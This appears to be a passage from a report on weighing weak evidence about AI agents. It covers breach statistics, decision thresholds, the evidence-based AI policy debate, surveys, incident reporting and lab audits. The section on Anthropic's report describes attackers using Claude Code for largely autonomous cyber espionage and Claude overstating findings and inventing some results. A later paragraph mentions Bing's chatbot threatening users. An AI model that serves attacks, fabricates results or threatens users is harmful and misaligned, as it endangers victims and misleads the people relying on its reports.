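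IBM may have used "malicious" loosely to mean all breaches, in which case the rise is real and the label is wrong. The press release doesn't make clear whether it did. Another release, IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), changes the definition again, because an AI "generated" breach sounds as if no person took part. An official who wants to update the committee's sheet should ask IBM for the number of AI-enabled breaches and the total number of breaches in each year before writing that AI-enabled breaches are up by half.

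It is doubtful that the one-in-six figure changed any decision. In *Threat Snapshot* (2025), the release that came with the sheet, the House Committee on Homeland Security tied the threats to the government shutdown then under way and to a lapse in the law that lets companies and government share information about attacks. The committee was using the sheet to argue for something it already wanted. In November the House passed the PILLAR Act, which would renew federal cybersecurity grants to states and cities and covers systems that use AI. The committee had approved that bill in September, weeks before the sheet came out, so the sheet can't have influenced its vote. The sheet might have influenced someone in the full House, but there is no public evidence that it did.

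### One company's evidence at a hearing

The 80% and the one in six were counts by people who could not see inside the attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on attacks it had seen for itself. It wrote that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

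Anthropic had the best access anyone could have to the AI's side of the operation, because the group's requests ran through its servers. In its report, it also admitted against its own interest that criminals or spies had turned Claude on other people, and that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. But the claim that Claude did the work of a team of skilled hackers also makes Claude look capable, and Anthropic argued that the same abilities make it valuable to defenders. As with DBS's count of its own agents, a grader could reasonably give the source a B but could not give the information a 1, because no second source had confirmed it. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same attackers.

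The 80% to 90% figure is the part most likely to be repeated and the hardest to interpret. Suppose an agent carries out 900 small operations in a campaign and people carry out 100. The agent has done 90% of the operations, but if the people chose every target and decided each time whether to go on, they made nearly all of the important decisions. Anthropic also had to correct another figure. It first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anyone who copied the first version had a rate hundreds of times too high.

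The House Committee on Homeland Security was more careful with Anthropic's report than with IBM's. The full heading of its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), published on 26 November, describes the operation as AI-assisted and partially autonomous. This wording is weaker than Anthropic's "AI-orchestrated" and better fits an operation in which people made the important decisions. Claims don't always get stronger as they approach government, and it probably helped that the committee's staff were working from the original report and not from a page of statistics.

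Two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security held the hearing, officially titled *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, on 17 December. According to Axios, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing what they learn about AI threats with the government and each other. Members can use a hearing to ask about what a written report leaves out, such as how Anthropic calculated the 80% to 90% figure or whether a government agency had confirmed any of it. But all the witnesses came from companies with something to gain from the subject, and a company's testimony about its own report doesn't independently confirm it.

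LaCasse writes in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that nobody made a concrete legislative proposal at the hearing. The report had reached testimony a little over a month after publication, but the available evidence doesn't show that it changed a decision.

A later law on sharing information would not supply that proof by itself. The committee was already pressing for better information-sharing in October, before Anthropic published its report, and could have passed the same law without it. Stronger evidence would be a provision on AI agents that is missing from a bill's draft before November but present in a later one, along with a memo or speech that gives Anthropic's report as the reason for adding it.

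## Deciding when the evidence is weak

Whether to act on a claim depends on how probable it is and how probable it must be before acting makes sense. Grades and likelihood ratios help only with the first question. The second depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose, so two people can agree about the evidence and still sensibly do different things. An official who finds that a figure is weak may therefore still have good reason to act before a better one is available.

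### How probable is probable enough

Let B be the benefit of acting if the claim is true and C the cost of acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. If the claim has probability p, acting brings an average gain of pB − (1 − p)C. That is above zero when

p > C/(B + C)

The manager considering customer-service agents put the probability that another company's agents resolve most cases at 39%, and we assume that similar agents would do as well for her. If she tries them in one product line, she loses $10,000 if they are poor and gains $40,000 if they are good. With C = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is 20%, so she should run the trial. She could also dismiss her support staff and hand every case to the agents. This would save $1 million if the agents are good, but if they are poor, she would lose customers and have to hire people again, at a cost of $4 million. With C = 4 and B =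 1, the threshold is 80%, so she should keep her staff.

| Evidence she has | Probability | Trial (needs 20%) | Replacing the staff (needs 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement | 39% | Yes | No |
| The announcement and a year-old audit | 74% | Yes | No |
| The announcement and a current audit | 84% | Yes | Yes |

Based on the announcement alone, the trial would gain her about $9,600 on average, and replacing the staff would lose her about $2 million. Other reasonable assumptions put the probability anywhere from 30% to 55%, but that whole range is between the two thresholds, so she doesn't need to settle on a number. But she needs to keep the grade separate from the decision. If she writes "probably true" in the file because she likes the idea of a cheap trial, a colleague may later use that grade to justify dismissing the staff.

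She can also estimate the value of better evidence. If she orders a current audit, there is a 31% chance that the auditor will correctly confirm the claim and a 6% chance that the auditor will wrongly confirm it. Replacing the staff only after a favourable audit would gain her about $70,000 on average, so she should pay up to that much for one. For the trial, the same audit is worth only about $2,300, because she would probably go ahead without it.

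The formula is based on average outcomes, so a firm should want to be more than 80% sure if a $4 million loss would bankrupt it. Changing the plan is often easier than improving the evidence. If the manager moves her staff to other work for six months instead of dismissing them, a failure might cost her $1 million, and the threshold falls to 50%.

### Should rules wait for better evidence?

A government that isn't sure whether AI agents cause serious harm has a similar choice. If the fear is unfounded, requiring companies to report serious failures costs them little, but banning agents in banking costs them a great deal. People who advise governments on AI disagree about how much evidence any new rule needs.

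Some people want rules to wait for better evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI models in September 2024, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the risk from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

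The threshold formula helps explain why that last objection is strong. If someone imagines a harm a thousand times as large as the cost of preventing it, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Nobody can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk without data, so a big enough imagined harm can justify almost any rule. But a government that does nothing is also guessing, because it assumes the probability is below the threshold. The objection is weaker for agents already in use, because data on their failures could exist, though much of it would come from the companies that run them.

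Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence favours inaction. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and a good safety record can hide others. Nine successful launches were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on its tenth. Requiring evidence before making rules also gives companies a reason not to collect it, and lawyers advise them not to write dangers down because an opponent could use the documents in court.

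Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

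The historical examples that Casper and colleagues cite are open to the same criticism as a vendor's case studies. They include tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where early warnings proved right, but no warnings that came to nothing. Others can ask for more evidence in good faith, even though tobacco companies did not. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it. That may be fair for the large developers they have in mind, several of which had already promised to do similar things, but the cost might not be negligible for a ten-person firm that had to document two agents.

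Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University has argued for parts of both positions. In 2024 he and 16 co-authors wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed policies that produce evidence, including outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had requested in the month of his veto. They also want officials to consider simulations, models and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened.

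Their best argument is that officials can't weigh evidence that only companies hold, and that having it would improve every later decision. But gathering evidence can become a way to avoid deciding. Casper and colleagues make this complaint about the 2024 article, whose milestones they find so vague that existing work arguably meets them already. A legislature could guard against this by writing into the law what evidence would trigger action. For example, the law could require companies to report the payments their agents get wrong, and require a person to approve every agent payment if more than five in a thousand are wrong. People who disagree about how often agents fail could still agree on that rule.

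The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The pace of change adds to the risk of waiting. The report, published in February, found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A regulator who had ordered a year-long study of the earlier agents would have received it after those agents were out of date.

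Bengio and colleagues make no recommendations, so a minister who accepts the dilemma still has to choose. The dilemma is hardest when the only options are a sweeping rule and no rule, but the manager's trial shows that there is often an option in between. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the report's writing group, so the three documents' agreement that more evidence is needed counts for less than it would if their authors were unconnected.

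### Getting better evidence on agents in use

Governments and companies could improve the evidence in at least four ways, and each would answer a different question.

| Measure | What it could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Official survey questions on agents | What share of businesses use them | Whether the agents work |
| Reporting duties | What goes wrong, and how | How often, unless someone also counts the agents |
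| Outside audits | Whether one company's claims are true | All other companies |
| Published questionnaires and raw counts | Whether a headline matches the answers | Whether the answers are true |

Britain has come closest to an official figure on agents. DSIT found that 7% of businesses with AI used agentic AI, but it interviewed only 645 businesses with AI, so the figure rests on about 45 of them. It surveyed businesses with at least five employees and spoke to the person in charge of technology, who may not know about agents that staff use on their own. Two-thirds of the businesses with AI also reported that people significantly check what it produces, and 2% reported no checking. But the question covered every kind of AI, and 85% of these businesses used text tools, so the answers are weak evidence about agents.

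The ONS surveys businesses every two weeks. Its questionnaire of 15 June 2026 lists six AI technologies, none of them agents (ONS, 2026), so a firm whose agent pays invoices would have to tick text generation or "Other". Another question lets a business answer that it uses AI only for tests or pilots, a distinction that many vendors blur. If the ONS added agents to the list and asked the same follow-up about them, it could estimate how many businesses have them in production. The survey would still leave out banks and insurers, because its sample excludes finance and insurance (ONS, 2026, reply to a freedom-of-information request).

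The European Union will not have a comparable figure soon. The European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1566* (2026), the Polish text of a July regulation, requires every member state to collect data on eight AI technologies for the 2027 business survey. The closest to an agent is AI that automates workflows or supports decisions, so a bank whose software suggests a credit limit would give the same answer as a bank whose agent grants the loan. Member states have until 5 October 2027 to send in their data, so a shared question on agents could not appear before the 2028 survey.

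Statisticians have reasons to be slow. Many tools now include AI or claim to, which makes it unclear what counts, according to ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of slides from a conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. Testing also takes time. The U.S. Census Bureau finished two rounds of tests on its latest AI supplement in June 2025 and planned to collect the answers in December, according to its *OMB Information Collection Request* (2025). It planned to run the supplement only once, so the supplement could not show a trend. Bonney and colleagues summarise the results without a separate figure for agents. They report that 66% of users rely on AI only to help with tasks, but that group could include people who use an agent to prepare a document for someone to sign.

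Statisticians could avoid some of the trouble by describing the behaviour instead of using the word "agent". They could ask, for example, "In the last two weeks, did any AI system in your business send messages, change records or make payments without a person approving each one?" A manager with a rebranded chatbot that only answers staff questions could truthfully say no. The question would miss agents that need approval for every step, so a second question would have to cover those.

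Requiring companies to report incidents would provide more information about failures than about adoption. If companies report 40 serious errors by agents in a year, the rate is 4% with 1,000 agents in use and 0.04% with 100,000. A rise in reports could mean that more agents are in use or that companies have become more willing to report. Requiring reports on how customers use a system would provide more information about adoption. When Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, only the EU required developers to file such usage reports after release, and only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary.

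These duties mostly fall on developers, and a developer may never learn that an agent paid the wrong supplier. The company that lost the money knows, so a duty meant to reveal how agents perform would have to cover companies that use them. Companies below a certain size, such as a ten-person firm, could be exempt.

Commitments to outside audits have advanced fastest. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. On 3 December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews.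 *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing the dates. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. In early December, a careful writer could say that the six companies had agreed to hire auditors, but not that they had hired them.

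The auditors' task is to monitor the safety of the companies' models. They might see how a developer's own agents behave inside the company, but they would learn little about how many customers run agents or how well those agents work. The public may not learn much either if the companies keep the findings private, as Anthropic did with most of METR's strongest evidence. The six companies could also ask their auditors to check published usage figures. For claims about results, it would be more useful for an auditor to visit a company that uses agents, such as DBS, count the agents and measure the time they save.

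Publishing questionnaires and raw counts takes the least effort, and statistical offices already do much of it. The ONS publishes its questions in full and includes the number of responses in its data tables. DSIT published its response rates, and Ireland's CSO has put the questionnaire for its *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026) online. The law forbids the ONS to publish figures that would identify a business, which rules out some breakdowns by size, but that would not stop a vendor from publishing totals for 740 anonymous executives.

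Neither the accord nor the EU regulation requires vendors to publish any of this, but governments could encourage it without a new law. A ministry or parliamentary committee could refuse to cite a survey unless its publisher has released the questions, the number of people who answered each one and how it found them. Under that rule, the staff who wrote that one in six breaches were "driven by" AI would have had IBM's exact question in front of them. Vendors want officials to quote their figures, so many would probably comply.
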